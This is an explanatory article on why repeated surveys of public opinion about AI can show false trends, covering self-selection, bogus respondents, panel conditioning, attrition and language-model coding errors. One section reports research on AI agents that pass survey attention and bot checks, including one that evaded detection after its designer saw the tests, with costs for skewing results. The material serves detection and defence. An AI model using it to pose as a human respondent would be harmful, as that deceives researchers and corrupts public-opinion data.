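In a hypothetical town of 100,000 people, 54% agree with the statement in both rounds, and 1,000 people answer each time. In the first round, 1% of each side take part, so the correlation between taking part and agreeing is zero and the survey finds 54%. In the second, 600 of the 54,000 who agree take part (1.1%), along with 400 of the 46,000 who don't (0.9%), so the survey finds 60%. The correlation is only 0.012, but f is 0.01, so √((1−f)/f) is 9.95, and the SD is 0.498. Multiplying the three gives an error of 0.06, which accounts for the whole six-point rise.

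Recruiting 10,000 people wouldn't help if those who agree were still more willing to take part, by the same amount. The survey would find 60% again, with a smaller margin of error. Meng calls this the big data paradox. Using data on support for Donald Trump in the 2016 US election, Meng found that answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as those from a simple random sample of 400.

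A trend can survive self-selection if the selection stays the same. When the population, the sample size and the spread of opinion are constant, only a change in the correlation matters:

**false shift = change in the correlation × √((1 − f) / f) × SD**

Organisers can't calculate the correlation without knowing the true answer. Researchers rarely have that answer, but for the US vaccination campaign of 2021 they could get it from official records of first doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared those records with three surveys. A survey of Facebook users collected about 250,000 responses a week, and by May it overstated uptake by 17 percentage points. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse, with about 75,000 responses a round, was 14 points too high, and both surveys had tiny margins of error. An Axios-Ipsos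 poll of about 1,000 people was off by 4 points, and its margin of error included the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

The two large surveys exaggerated the rise in vaccination as well as its level, because their errors were only a few points in January and grew afterwards. Bradley and colleagues attribute this mainly to a growing correlation between being vaccinated and answering the survey. By April, the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a simple random sample of fewer than 10 people.

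Both large surveys sent invitations at random, one to Facebook users and the other to households with a known phone number or email address, so neither was an opt-in sample in the usual sense. People still chose whether to respond. The Facebook survey didn't weight by education, and people without a college degree were underrepresented by nearly 20 points. The Household Pulse weighted by education and race and was still 14 points off, so standard demographic weights are not enough to make a sample comparable.

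### Professional and bogus respondents

Some volunteers take surveys for regular income. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) obtained the records of 408 people on Prolific, the recruitment service that Global Dialogues uses. They had completed 712,930 studies in just over three years, or about 1,750 each. Members of Pew Research Center's panel average fewer than two surveys a month, according to the center's *Q&A*. Someone who has answered hundreds of questionnaires may be unrepresentative of the public, although practice doesn't make people careless.

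Bogus respondents are a more serious problem. They make no effort to answer truthfully and just want to finish quickly and get paid. In November 2024, Mercer gave 11,114 opt-in respondents four trap questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no. Of these respondents, 6% said they used a social network that doesn't exist, 10% said they had visited the International Space Station, and 18% failed at least one trap. Courthouse News' *Study Finds Online Surveys Vulnerable to Bad Data* describes an earlier Pew study that put bogus respondents at 4% to 7%. That study used different tests and samples, so the figures don't establish a trend.

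Bogus answers rarely cancel out, because they favour "yes" and whatever is at the top of the list. An influx of bogus respondents could therefore raise agreement with most of a consultation's 60 statements at once. In Mercer's survey, moving an answer to the top of the list raised its share by an average of 7 points across 13 questions, but by only 3 points once everyone who failed a trap question was removed.

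The distortion is worst among respondents who say they are young or Hispanic. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* describes a 2023 opt-in poll in which 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3% of adults under 30 agreed. In another opt-in survey, 12% of supposed under-30s and 24% of supposed Hispanic respondents said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Bogus respondents often claim to belong to these groups, perhaps because surveys have too few members of them and are less likely to turn them away. An organiser who finds that young people have suddenly become more permissive about AI should first check whether bogus respondents caused the change.

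Screening out bogus respondents can create a shift. Before any screening, Mercer's sample split evenly between Trump and Kamala Harris in the 2024 election. Removing people who failed the traps put Harris 3 points ahead, and a commercial screening service put her 6 points ahead. Trump won, so both screens moved the sample further from the true result. Bogus respondents had tended to say they voted for the winner, which hid an excess of Harris voters among the genuine respondents. If a consultation adopts a stricter screen in its second round, it should apply the same screen to the first, which is possible only if it kept the raw answers and the first round included the same checks.

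Identity checks can also make a sample worse. When Mercer kept only people whose name and address matched a national voter database, just 36% of the sample remained, and the share who said yes to nearly everything rose from 7% to 12%. Half the sample had declined to give their details, and most of those people were genuine respondents. In a consultation on AI, a check like this could also remove the people who care most about privacy, whose views on AI may differ from other people's.

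### Answers written by AI

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an automated respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. Westwood also calculated that between 10 and 52 such respondents would have changed which candidate was leading in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 election. The polls averaged about 1,600 people, but so few automated respondents would have been enough because the results were very close.

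Westwood's study shows that software can complete a survey convincingly, but not how often this happens. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that the study treats three problems as one. A person may ask a chatbot for help with an answer, a person may give an AI agent a link and let it complete the survey, or an agent may join a survey platform and maintain a believable account by itself, despite checks on its identity, device and past behaviour. They argue that Westwood showed only that an agent can complete a survey it has been given, which is much easier than maintaining an account on a platform. One of them works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound.

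Estimates of how many people use AI to answer surveys vary widely. According to Westwood, who cites *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025), 34% of Prolific participants said they had used AI on open-ended questions. In a pilot for *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question, though some may have had innocent reasons. But in *Hybrid Panels* (2026), only 6% of about 1,200 Prolific participants said they used AI to write or choose answers, and 73% said they didn't use it at all.

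Sehgal and colleagues observed ChatGPT use in studies directly, by matching people's ChatGPT histories to their Prolific records. Of these people, 68% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it had contributed to only 1% of their submissions, with no detectable increase over three years. The 5% who used it most produced 64% of the assisted submissions. The 1% could be too low because most of these people also used other AI services, which the study didn't cover, but it could also be too high for Prolific as a whole because everyone in the study used ChatGPT at least weekly.

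The 34% and the 1% are compatible because the first is a share of people facing the kind of question that takes most effort, while the second is a share of submissions across every kind of study. Chatbot use is likely to be higher when a consultation asks participants to explain their rankings, as OpenAI's did, than when it gives them a list of statements to tick. But closed questions are also affected. About half of the assisted submissions included help with a choice, rating or exact answer, and 55% involved AI-supplied content for something subjective, such as an attitude.

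### Which platforms have the problem

Two studies from 2026 looked for surveys completed by software. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that a Prolific-funded team tested about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and flagged fewer than 1%. The team also flagged about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth platform, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were of poor quality, which suggests they came from old-fashioned scripts rather than chatbots, since chatbots outperformed people on most of the same quality measures. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial interest and that outsiders can't examine its detection tool.

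In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) published their materials and checked their tests on 211 people who took the survey in person. Only 2.4% of them failed any of the five best tests, compared with 6% on Prolific, 20% on Qualtrics and 41% on Mechanical Turk. The platform samples were small (76 to 205 people each), and some failures may be people who pasted text or looked things up. Even those who doubt that bots are the main problem don't dispute that fraud exists. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports research by Leib Litman, who found that many apparent bots were people abroad with little English, taking surveys for money.

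The two detection studies found different overall rates of false answers, but in both, Mechanical Turk had by far the highest rate. For measuring a trend, this difference between suppliers matters more than the average rate, because an organiser who changes supplier may change the share of false answers by tens of percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues also asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. The average rating was 2.47 among responses that failed the tests and 1.04 among those that passed. It was 2.33 among Mechanical Turk respondents and 0.86 among people who answered in person. After the researchers removed the suspect responses, the difference between the Mechanical Turk and in-person groups was no longer statistically significant. Anyone who surveyed people in person one year and on Mechanical Turk the next could have wrongly reported a large change in moral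 opinion.

A public link with no recruitment is riskier still. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey that received 32 responses in its first three weeks and had a total of 2,334 by the fourth. The researchers suspected that AI had generated most of them. *Using Epidemiological Test Diagnostics to Select Fraud Detection Methods* pooled 13 studies of fraudulent responses and found that 61% of responses were fraudulent, but researchers are more likely to write about fraud when they have had a lot of it.

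### Six false points

Suppose one answer in six in the second round of the invented consultation comes from bots, and the bots agree with the statement about legal requests 90% of the time. The other 833 respondents are people, 54% of whom agree, just as in the first round. That makes 450 people and 150 bots, or 600 out of 1,000. The survey reports 60%, and the whole six-point rise is false. In general, if the first round had no bots:

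**false shift = share of bots × (agreement among bots − agreement among people)**

| Share of answers from bots | Reported agreement | False rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 54.4% | 0.4 points |
| 6% | 56.2% | 2.2 points |
| One in six | 60.0% | 6.0 points |
| 41% | 68.8% | 14.8 points |

Ninety percent agreement among bots is plausible, because answers from a single model can be very uniform. When Westwood's automated respondent was asked to name America's main military rival, it chose China 86% of the time, even though each run used a different invented identity. It is less plausible that one in six respondents would be bots. That share would be surprising on Prolific, if the estimates above are right, but not on Mechanical Turk or in a survey open to anyone with the link.

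As with other biases, a constant share of bots would cancel out when rounds are compared. If bots had supplied one answer in six in both rounds, agreement would have been 60% each time. If the organisers then removed all the bots, agreement would fall by six points and the public would seem to have become more paternalistic.

### Keeping false answers out

Reading the answers is not a reliable way to detect AI respondents. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) found that software could recognise text a chatbot had written from scratch, but did little better than chance on surveys an AI agent had completed in character. Looking for patterns across all of a respondent's answers raised the chance of ranking a random agent as more suspicious than a random person from 61% to 75%, where guessing would give 50%.

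Tests of how respondents interact with the page work better. Zhang and colleagues' tests caught every commercial agent that worked unaided, and nearly everyone in the in-person group passed. One agent escaped detection after its designer had seen the tests, but it cost $6.23 to run per survey, and each survey paid $1. That would deter someone who wants the money, but it might not deter someone who wants to change a developer's rules. At that price, 167 answers would cost about $1,000, though that person would also need 167 credible accounts. Zhang and colleagues recommend changing the tests regularly. Organisers who are tracking a trend should run the old and new tests together for one round at each change.

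Simpler measures also help. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that asking respondents whether they had used AI worked surprisingly well. In *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025), 181 of 182 people on Prolific solved a visual puzzle meant to stop bots, taking about 11 seconds on average, so such a check need not drive away genuine participants. Because so few people account for most chatbot use, Sehgal and colleagues suggest that platforms vet participants on their record across many studies.

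No screen is perfect, so some of the false shift will remain. If a screen removes 80% of the bots in the invented second round and mistakenly removes 2% of the people, agreement will be 55.4%.

### Countries that come and go

International surveys can openly change their samples by adding or dropping countries. The Ipsos AI Monitor has asked about AI every year since 2022. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the share of respondents who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, but notes that the set of countries has changed over time. The 2025 survey covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries, and Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) covers 32 countries.

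National differences are large enough that changing which countries are surveyed can shift a global average. If an average counts 30 countries equally, replacing three countries at 40% with three at 80% raises it by four percentage points, even if nobody has changed their mind. Readers may not notice such a swap. Stanford HAI's figures for 2025 include Chinese data that Ipsos supplied but may not have published in its own reports, so the two organisations' global averages may not cover the same countries.

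The remedy is a fixed-composition comparison, which recalculates every round using only the countries that took part in all of them. If few countries did, the organiser can compare each pair of neighbouring rounds using the countries they share, and add up the changes. A rough version of this test, over a longer period, supports the Monitor's rise in optimism. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of respondents seeing more benefits than drawbacks rose by 12 points in Germany, 10 in France, 9 in China and 5 in Great Britain. A change in the list of countries can't explain a rise within one country.

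The same method works for age groups or AI users, as long as the organiser defines them the same way each time. It can't correct for changes within a group. Stanford HAI warns that online surveys in emerging economies overrepresent younger, urban and more educated people. As internet access spreads in these countries, their online populations will change, and survey results may change as well.

### A random sample to check against

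Organisers can get outside evidence on all of these problems from a probability-based sample, in which researchers choose people at random from a list covering nearly the whole population. Pew Research Center draws home addresses at random and writes to them by post, so people can't sign themselves up even once. Such samples still involve self-selection, because people can decline to join or drop out later. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) gives a cumulative response rate of 3% after counting both groups. Meng's formula applies to these samples too, but the Axios-Ipsos vaccine poll, which recruited this way, was far more accurate than the much larger surveys.

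Probability samples are expensive, and Pew acknowledges that opt-in polls can give similar results when measuring the opinions of all adults. A consultation could therefore keep its opt-in sample for most of the 60 statements and put a few important ones to a probability sample in every round. It could also set its weights using a probability sample like the one in Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), which asked 2,015 randomly recruited US adults in October 2026 how they use AI.

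If agreement rises by six points among the volunteers and by one point in the probability sample, the extra five points probably come from a change in who volunteered, or from false answers. But with 1,000 people in each of the four samples, the five-point gap has a standard error of 3.1 points, so it could still be chance. Samples of 4,000 would reduce the error to 1.6 points, which is a reason to check two or three statements thoroughly instead of 20 superficially.

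## Does taking part repeatedly change what people answer?

An organiser can keep the mix of volunteers the same by surveying the same people in every round. But responding to 60 statements about AI in one round may change how people answer in the next. Survey researchers call this panel conditioning.

Taking part repeatedly can affect answers in repeated cross-sections as well as in panels. Pennay, Slamowicz and Lavrakas (2024) explain in *Investigating the effects of panel conditioning on the measurement of attitudes* that a repeated survey on an online panel may reach people who answered the same questions in an earlier round. A consultation that recruits 1,000 people from Prolific every year could have the same problem unless it excludes earlier participants.

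### How one answer can influence the next

According to the cognitive stimulus hypothesis, survey questions prompt people to think further about a topic, which may change their later answers. Suppose someone who has never considered the matter disagrees in the first round that an AI system should help with a legal request it thinks is bad for the user. They keep thinking about it, read an article and argue with a friend. By the second round, their view may be firmer and more consistent with their other answers, and it may also have changed. *Monitoring Attitudes Over Time* (2025) examines whether changes in panel members' attitudes are real or come from repeated interviewing.

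Other kinds of conditioning change how people answer without changing what they think. Participants may remember their earlier answer and repeat it to seem consistent. They may learn that some answers lead to extra questions, and avoid those answers to finish sooner. Or they may come to trust the researchers and admit to views they first withheld. Halpern-Manners (2013), in *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Social Science Surveys*, adds that people come to better understand how surveys work, which can make their later answers more accurate. Even this gain in accuracy can create a false trend, because it makes the second round differ from the first.

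### Asking often and asking rarely

Pew Research Center's *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* (2021) describes an experiment on its own panel. After everyone had answered a survey about news, Pew sent a random 1,000 members no surveys on the topic for 11 months and invited the other 10,855 to six more. Pew then asked both groups and a batch of new recruits some of the original questions.

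Of the members Pew had questioned frequently, 50% said they followed government and current affairs most of the time, compared with 57% of those it had not. The main worry had been the opposite, that frequent questioning would make people follow the news more. Pew thinks the frequently questioned members had probably become more honest about their modest interest, and concludes that conditioning does little harm to its results.

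That explanation is plausible, but Pew couldn't check how closely members followed current affairs, and it acknowledges that tired or hurried members might have given the same answers. For measuring a trend, the size of the difference matters more than its cause, and seven points is more than the whole shift in the invented consultation. If members overstated their interest at first and answered honestly later, the panel would show a decline in interest that never happened.

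Pew also compared members who had joined in different years. It found no significant difference in party identification in 20 comparisons, and so no sign of conditioning, but it did find signs of conditioning in voter registration. In October 2018, 76% of that year's recruits were registered, compared with 82% of those who had joined in 2014. The newest members had the lowest rate every time Pew looked, perhaps because joining the panel reminds people to register.

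Cornesse, Blom and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on Panel Conditioning Effects when Increasing the Surveying Frequency*, tested a much more intensive schedule. The German Internet Panel normally surveys its members every two months. In March 2020 the researchers randomly chose 5,598 members to receive 16 extra weekly surveys about the pandemic, and left 799 on the usual schedule. They compared both groups' answers to the regular surveys over the next year and a half.

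Of 112 comparisons, 21 were significant at first, but only five remained so after the researchers corrected for the number of tests and adjusted for demographic differences. Four of the five concerned the pandemic. People who had taken the weekly surveys felt 0.8 points less personally threatened by the virus on an 11-point scale, but were more concerned about it in general. They were also more in favour of giving the German states greater powers in a pandemic, and this difference appeared more than a year after the weekly surveys had ended. The direction of these effects would have been hard for an organiser to predict.

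Cornesse and colleagues call conditioning a minor issue, which seems fair for questions on unrelated topics. But with only 799 people in the smaller group, a difference on a yes-or-no question near 50% would have to be about six points to remain significant after their correction. Before the correction, 8 of the 22 comparisons that mentioned COVID-19 were significant, compared with 7 of the 61 on unrelated topics. Everyone in the experiment had also received at least ten earlier invitations, so the results show how extra surveys affect experienced members, not how a first survey affects a newcomer.

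### Saving effort

Kraemer, Silber and colleagues (2023), in *Satisficing Response Behavior Across Time*, tested whether people learn to take shortcuts. They surveyed members of a German opt-in panel six times. A random half got the same questions in every round, and the other half got those questions only in the last. To measure shortcuts, they varied the form of the questions, such as the order of the answers. In the first round, 78% of people said the state should be responsible for housing when that answer came first, compared with 50% when it came last.

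This 28-point gap narrowed to between 14 and 21 points in the later rounds. Across six such tests, shortcuts were common throughout but did not consistently rise or fall. People who had seen the questions six times took no more shortcuts than people seeing them for the first time. The main analysis covered only 552 people, who may have learned their shortcuts in other surveys long before this one. Still, shortcuts that stay constant should distort a trend very little.

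Experience had more effect in the GESIS Panel, whose members were drawn at random from German population registers. In *Panel Conditioning in A Probability-based Longitudinal study*, Kraemer, Silber and colleagues (2023) compared three groups who had joined at different times. The most experienced members were 6 percentage points more likely to speed through the questionnaire than the least experienced. They were also more likely to refuse sensitive questions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that trust grows over time. They were no more likely to say "don't know" or choose the first answer.

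### Remembering the last answer

Rettig and Struminskaya (2023), in *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys*, asked 3,809 members of the German Internet Panel to recall answers they had given on an 11-point scale four months earlier. People claimed to remember in 31% of cases, and 34% of those recollections were exactly right. When people said they couldn't remember, 27% of their best estimates were still right, presumably because their opinion hadn't changed or they were lucky. Memory therefore explains only the 7-point difference in the 31% of cases where people claimed to remember, or about 2% of all answers.

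People remember their earlier answers much better over short gaps. Rettig and Struminskaya cite a 1990 study in which about 70% of people correctly repeated an answer after nine minutes and about 40% after two weeks. If organisers repeat a few statements after a week to estimate how often answers flip at random, some participants will repeat their earlier answers from memory, so the estimate will be too low. Mixing the repeated statements with new ones may help. A longer gap would weaken memory further but give people more time to change their minds.

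### Do views become firmer?

If taking part made people's views firmer, their answers should agree more closely from one round to the next. Pennay and colleagues tested this with 1,333 members of the Life in Australia panel who answered the same 28 questions each July from 2018 to 2021. Agreement between consecutive years' answers rose for 15 questions and fell for 13, and only five of these trends were statistically significant.

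A rise in consistency would have been hard to interpret anyway, because people might have repeated their answers out of habit. The answers also moved slightly towards socially approved positions on topics such as immigration, mostly in 2021. Nearly everyone in the study had joined the panel at the same time, so Pennay and colleagues had no group of newer members to compare them with and can't rule out that Australians' attitudes really changed.

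### Why AI norms may be more exposed

The results of these studies differ partly because the surveys covered different topics. Pew's panel covers many topics, which gives members little reason to dwell on any one of them. *Panel Conditioning* (Bilgen and Dutwin, 2023) reports similarly small effects in AmeriSpeak, a panel that NORC runs for many clients. Bilgen and Dutwin see the greatest risk in repeated knowledge questions. NORC and Pew both have a stake in showing that their own panels are reliable, but the German experiment also found few effects on topics the extra surveys didn't cover.

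Taking part probably also changes settled views less than unsettled ones. Pew suggests that a survey is unlikely to change someone's idea of God, but that a question about an unfamiliar politician may lead them to find out more and form an opinion. This fits Pew's finding that taking part did not affect party identification.

A consultation on AI norms has both risk factors. It returns to the same topic every round, and many participants may have no settled view of it. It may also explain the issues before asking about them. None of these experiments asked about AI norms, so the size of the effect is unknown, and the small effects in general-purpose panels are only weak evidence that it would be small here.

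Longer gaps between rounds should reduce conditioning. In a separate experiment, Halpern-Manners found that it was stronger when surveys were a month apart than when they were a year apart. Bilgen and Dutwin recommend longer gaps and, where possible, different people in each round. But the German result on state powers suggests that a year may not always be long enough.

### Views that form through taking part

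A participant might think hard about the statement on legal requests after the first round and decide that adults should be free to make their own mistakes. If that view lasts, this person's values may really have changed, but that isn't evidence of a change among the millions of people who were never asked. Cornesse and colleagues point out that reflection may be good for participants, but it makes them differ from the population they are supposed to represent.

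Consultations built around discussion are designed to produce this difference. Experiments in several countries have found that many people change their position within a single survey when they hear a counterargument, so an hour of discussion could easily shift opinions more than they typically shift between rounds.

A developer may reasonably care more about what people think after an hour's discussion than about their first reaction. Answers given after discussion are evidence of what the public might conclude if it had the same opportunity, and organisers should report them as such. To measure a trend in considered opinion, organisers need new participants in every round and the same briefing and discussion format. They should also ask the main questions before the discussion, so that they can compare those answers across rounds to see whether the wider public's views have changed.

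Some people would change their answers even without a discussion, so comparing answers before and after doesn't isolate the discussion's effect. A randomly chosen group that answers twice without any discussion would show how many people change their answers anyway.

### People who leave

Panels also change because members drop out. The General Social Survey selected 2,000 people who had responded in 2006 for further interviews. According to NORC's *GSS Panel Data Release Notes* (2011), interviewers reached 1,536 of them in 2008 and 1,276 in 2010. In the six-round experiment on shortcuts, between 36% and 47% of people had left by the last round.

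Drop-out creates a false shift when the people who leave would have answered differently from those who stay. In the Life in Australia panel, people who completed all four rounds were more likely than the others to be male, over 54 and university-educated, and to vote conservative. Weighting can correct for characteristics like these, but not for differences between leavers and stayers within each group. In the experiment on shortcuts, the people who left took about as many shortcuts as those who stayed, so drop-out doesn't always bias a result.

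Organisers can remove some of the bias by comparing returning participants' answers with their own earlier answers rather than with those of the whole first round. This doesn't remove conditioning, because everyone in the comparison has answered before.

### Comparing old members with new ones

To separate conditioning from a change in public opinion, organisers need people who are answering for the first time in the same round. They can recruit these people through a refreshment sample, a batch of new panel members. A rotating panel has one in every round because each group of members leaves after a fixed number of interviews and a new group replaces it. In *An Analysis of Panel Attrition and Panel Change* (2010), Smith and Son describe such a design for the General Social Survey, with a new sample, a group on its second interview and a group on its third in the same round.

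A simple comparison between old and new members mixes conditioning with drop-out, because the old members are the ones who stayed. To avoid this, Halpern-Manners compared the 2008 answers of 1,536 people who had started in 2006 with those of 1,581 people who started in 2008 and came back in 2010. Everyone in both groups was willing to be interviewed at least twice, but only the first group had answered before.

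Of 297 questions, 35 differed at the 5% level, against about 15 expected by chance, and 21 differed at the 1% level, against about three. Conditioning therefore seems to affect a minority of questions. Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche (2017) also conclude, in *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey*, that it affects at least some. The method's main drawback is that organisers must wait another round to learn which new recruits will return.

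Suppose the organisers of the invented consultation try to survey the same 1,000 people twice, but only 800 come back. They also recruit 1,000 new people for the second round, in the same way as before. Agreement with the statement about legal requests is as follows:

| Group | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 original members | 54% | Not available |
| The 800 who stayed | 56% | 60% |
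| The 200 who left | 46% | Not available |
| 1,000 new recruits | Not available | 55% |

Anyone who compared 54% with 60% would report a six-point rise. The other figures divide it into three parts:

**change in the public = 55 − 54 = 1 point**

**drop-out effect = 56 − 54 = 2 points**

**conditioning effect = (60 − 56) − 1 = 3 points**

The third calculation assumes that, without the first survey, the people who stayed would have moved by one point like everyone else. They might not have, for example if they follow news about AI more closely. The organisers can check this by using Halpern-Manners's method after a third round. If the assumption holds, about 57% of the new recruits who return for the third round should have agreed in the second, three points below the experienced members' 60%.

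The estimated three-point conditioning effect has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so its 95% interval runs from about −2 to 8. With four times as many people in every group, the standard error would fall to 1.2 points and a three-point effect would be statistically significant. The estimated one-point change in the public has a standard error of 2.2 points, as it would with any two separate samples of 1,000. The organisers can use the panel to learn which people changed their answers and why, but should estimate the trend from the new recruits.

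OpenAI's CoVal study had 685 returning participants and 297 new ones. If all of them had answered the same yes-or-no question, the two groups would have needed to differ by about seven percentage points for the gap to be statistically significant. To measure conditioning, a consultation therefore needs a refreshment sample about as large as its panel, not just enough newcomers to replace the people who left.

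## Can the software that summarises answers create a shift?

Most of the results so far come from answers people chose from a list or scale. Many consultations also ask people to write down their reasons, and organisers increasingly use language models to sort the thousands of replies into themes. If they change the model, its instructions or the list of themes between rounds, the findings can change even if every participant writes the same reply.

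Closed questions avoid the problem. Participants in the Anthropic Public Record picked their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17, so Anthropic had no free text to interpret for that result. But participants couldn't name a hope that wasn't on the list.

### From a written reply to a rule

For CoVal, participants wrote their own criteria for a good chatbot reply. Hitzig and colleagues used language models to remove criteria that were unclear, self-contradictory or irrelevant, which left around 15,000, including some that the researchers had supplied. To produce a shorter version, they used language models, with human review, to merge overlapping criteria and pick up to four highly rated, compatible ones for each prompt. For a prompt about polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion asked for Islamic context and another asked for no religious commentary unless the user wanted it. The shorter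 version contains neither. If a newer model kept one of them in a second round, the public's view on religious content would seem to have changed, even if participants had written the same criteria.

The procedure for drafting rules can also create an apparent shift. OpenAI had a model draft changes to the Model Spec, either from large batches of conversations or from one conversation at a time, and the two sets of proposals overlapped substantially. But in one case, a researcher inferred that participants would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, and the automated procedure missed this. An organiser who switched from the researcher to the automated procedure might conclude that the public had stopped caring about this.

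For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, Claude interviewed 80,508 of its users and then classified their answers. It assigned each person one main hope but any number of concerns. Some people first talked about productivity and later explained that they wanted more time with their families. Claude put 19% of people under "professional excellence" and 11% under "time freedom". A classifier that gave more weight to people's first answers would widen that gap.

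The UK government has a similar tool, Consult, which generates themes for each question in a public consultation and matches responses to them, according to the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025).

| Step | Example | How the result could change |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | Models removed unclear criteria from CoVal | A stricter model discards more short or clumsy replies |
| Translation | Claude classified interviews in 70 languages | The German "Bevormundung" becomes "paternalism" in one round and "being patronised" in the next |
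| Grouping | Consult generates a list of themes | A new list splits "freedom" into "privacy" and "choice" |
| Counting | Claude gave each person one main hope | Allowing several hopes raises most of the shares |
| Summarising | A model helped cut CoVal to four criteria per prompt | A less common view drops out |
| Drafting a rule | A model proposed changes to the Model Spec | Another model interprets the existing rules differently |

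Organisers don't always publish these details. Zarinah Agnew, research director of the Collective Intelligence Project, reports that Global Dialogues participants who had thought an AI might be conscious cited personal experience, while those who had never thought so tended to reject the idea outright. Agnew doesn't describe how the project sorted these explanations, so an outsider couldn't repeat the analysis on a later round.

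### Four models read the same comments

In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four language models the same 1,260 public comments on a US rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food benefits. On 150 comments that the researchers had coded themselves, the models told support from opposition with 91% to 97% accuracy, whichever model or prompt the researchers used.

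The models agreed far less about people's reasons. When they labelled the main argument without a set list, all four labels matched for only 1.4% of comments. For one convenience store worker's objection, one model gave "inventory waste" and another "small store burden", both reasonable because the worker mentioned both problems. Giving the models a list of 17 categories that experts had drawn up raised full agreement to 29.9%.

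With that list, the models' accuracy on themes ranged from 41% to 70%. Najera and colleagues ran each model ten times, and its accuracy typically varied by only 1 to 3 percentage points. An organiser who tests a model by running it twice may therefore find it very consistent, but still get different results after switching to another model. One model also produced anywhere from 196 to 288 themes depending on how the prompt was worded, though differences between models were generally larger than differences between prompts. The study didn't compare old and new versions of the same model, so it doesn't show how much a routine update would matter.

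A consultation can therefore track support and opposition through a change of model with some confidence, but not the popularity of particular reasons.

### A false fall of five points

Suppose the invented consultation asks people to explain their answer to the statement about legal requests. In both rounds, 300 of the 1,000 replies say that adults should be free to make their own mistakes. A model's sensitivity is the share of these 300 replies in which it detects that theme. Its specificity is the share of the other 700 in which it correctly finds the theme absent. Between rounds, the organisers replace their model with a more cautious one.

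| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 80% |
| Specificity | 95% | 98% |
| Correct detections | 270 | 240 |
| False detections | 35 | 14 |
| Reported share | 30.5% | 25.4% |
| Overall accuracy | 93.5% | 92.6% |

The organisers would report a five-point fall in concern for personal freedom, with a z-score of 2.5, although nothing had changed. Checking overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the error, because the two models are almost equally accurate. *Not in My Backyard* (2025) points out that standard agreement scores can hide a model's tendency to over-count or under-count a category.

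Even a correct total can be misleading. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) describes a model that labelled 43.0% of a set of tweets as hateful, exactly the true figure. It had missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others, and the errors happened to cancel out. They wouldn't cancel at another level. If the true share fell to 30% and the error rates stayed the same, the model would report 37%, and a 13-point fall would look like a 6-point one. When the error rates are constant:

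**reported change = true change × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

Like random flips in people's answers, constant coding errors shrink real changes but don't create false ones.

### Correcting the count

An organiser who knows a model's error rates can work back to the true share with a formula that Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

**true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

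This gives (0.305 − 0.05) / 0.85 for the first round and (0.254 − 0.02) / 0.78 for the second. Both equal 30%, so the corrected figures no longer show the false fall.

To use the formula, the organisers need people to code a random sample of replies in each round, and they have to treat those codes as correct. If people code 500 of the 1,000 replies, the corrected first-round share has a standard error of 1.7 points. Using only the 500 human codes would give 2.0 points, which is hardly worse. With 50,000 replies and the same 500 human codes, the corrected share would have a standard error of 1.3 points. The model is therefore most useful when there are far more replies than people could read.

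*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) explains how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. When violations are rare, false detections cause most of the error, so rare themes in a consultation also need particular care. In the invented consultation, a theme truly present in 2% of replies would be measured at 6.7% with the first model and 3.6% with its replacement, so it would seem to have lost almost half its support.

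The correction can also fail when errors are more common in some replies than in others. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) found that correcting for measured error rates did not repair the bias in model-coded studies of online conversations, because the result depended on where in a conversation the errors fell. A consultation could have a similar problem even if it uses the same model every round. Suppose the model detects a theme in 95% of the long replies that contain it but only 80% of the short ones. If long replies grow from a third of the total to two-thirds, perhaps because more people use chatbots to write them, a theme that stays at 30% of replies will appear to rise by 1.5 points. Error rates from the first round won't correct this, so people need to code new replies each round, including enough short and long ones to measure the model's errors on each.

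### How often the choice of model changes the conclusion

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often labelling errors by language models lead researchers to a wrong conclusion. They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science, then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos are more right-wing on economics than Labour ones. Comparing two rounds of consultation replies is the same kind of test.

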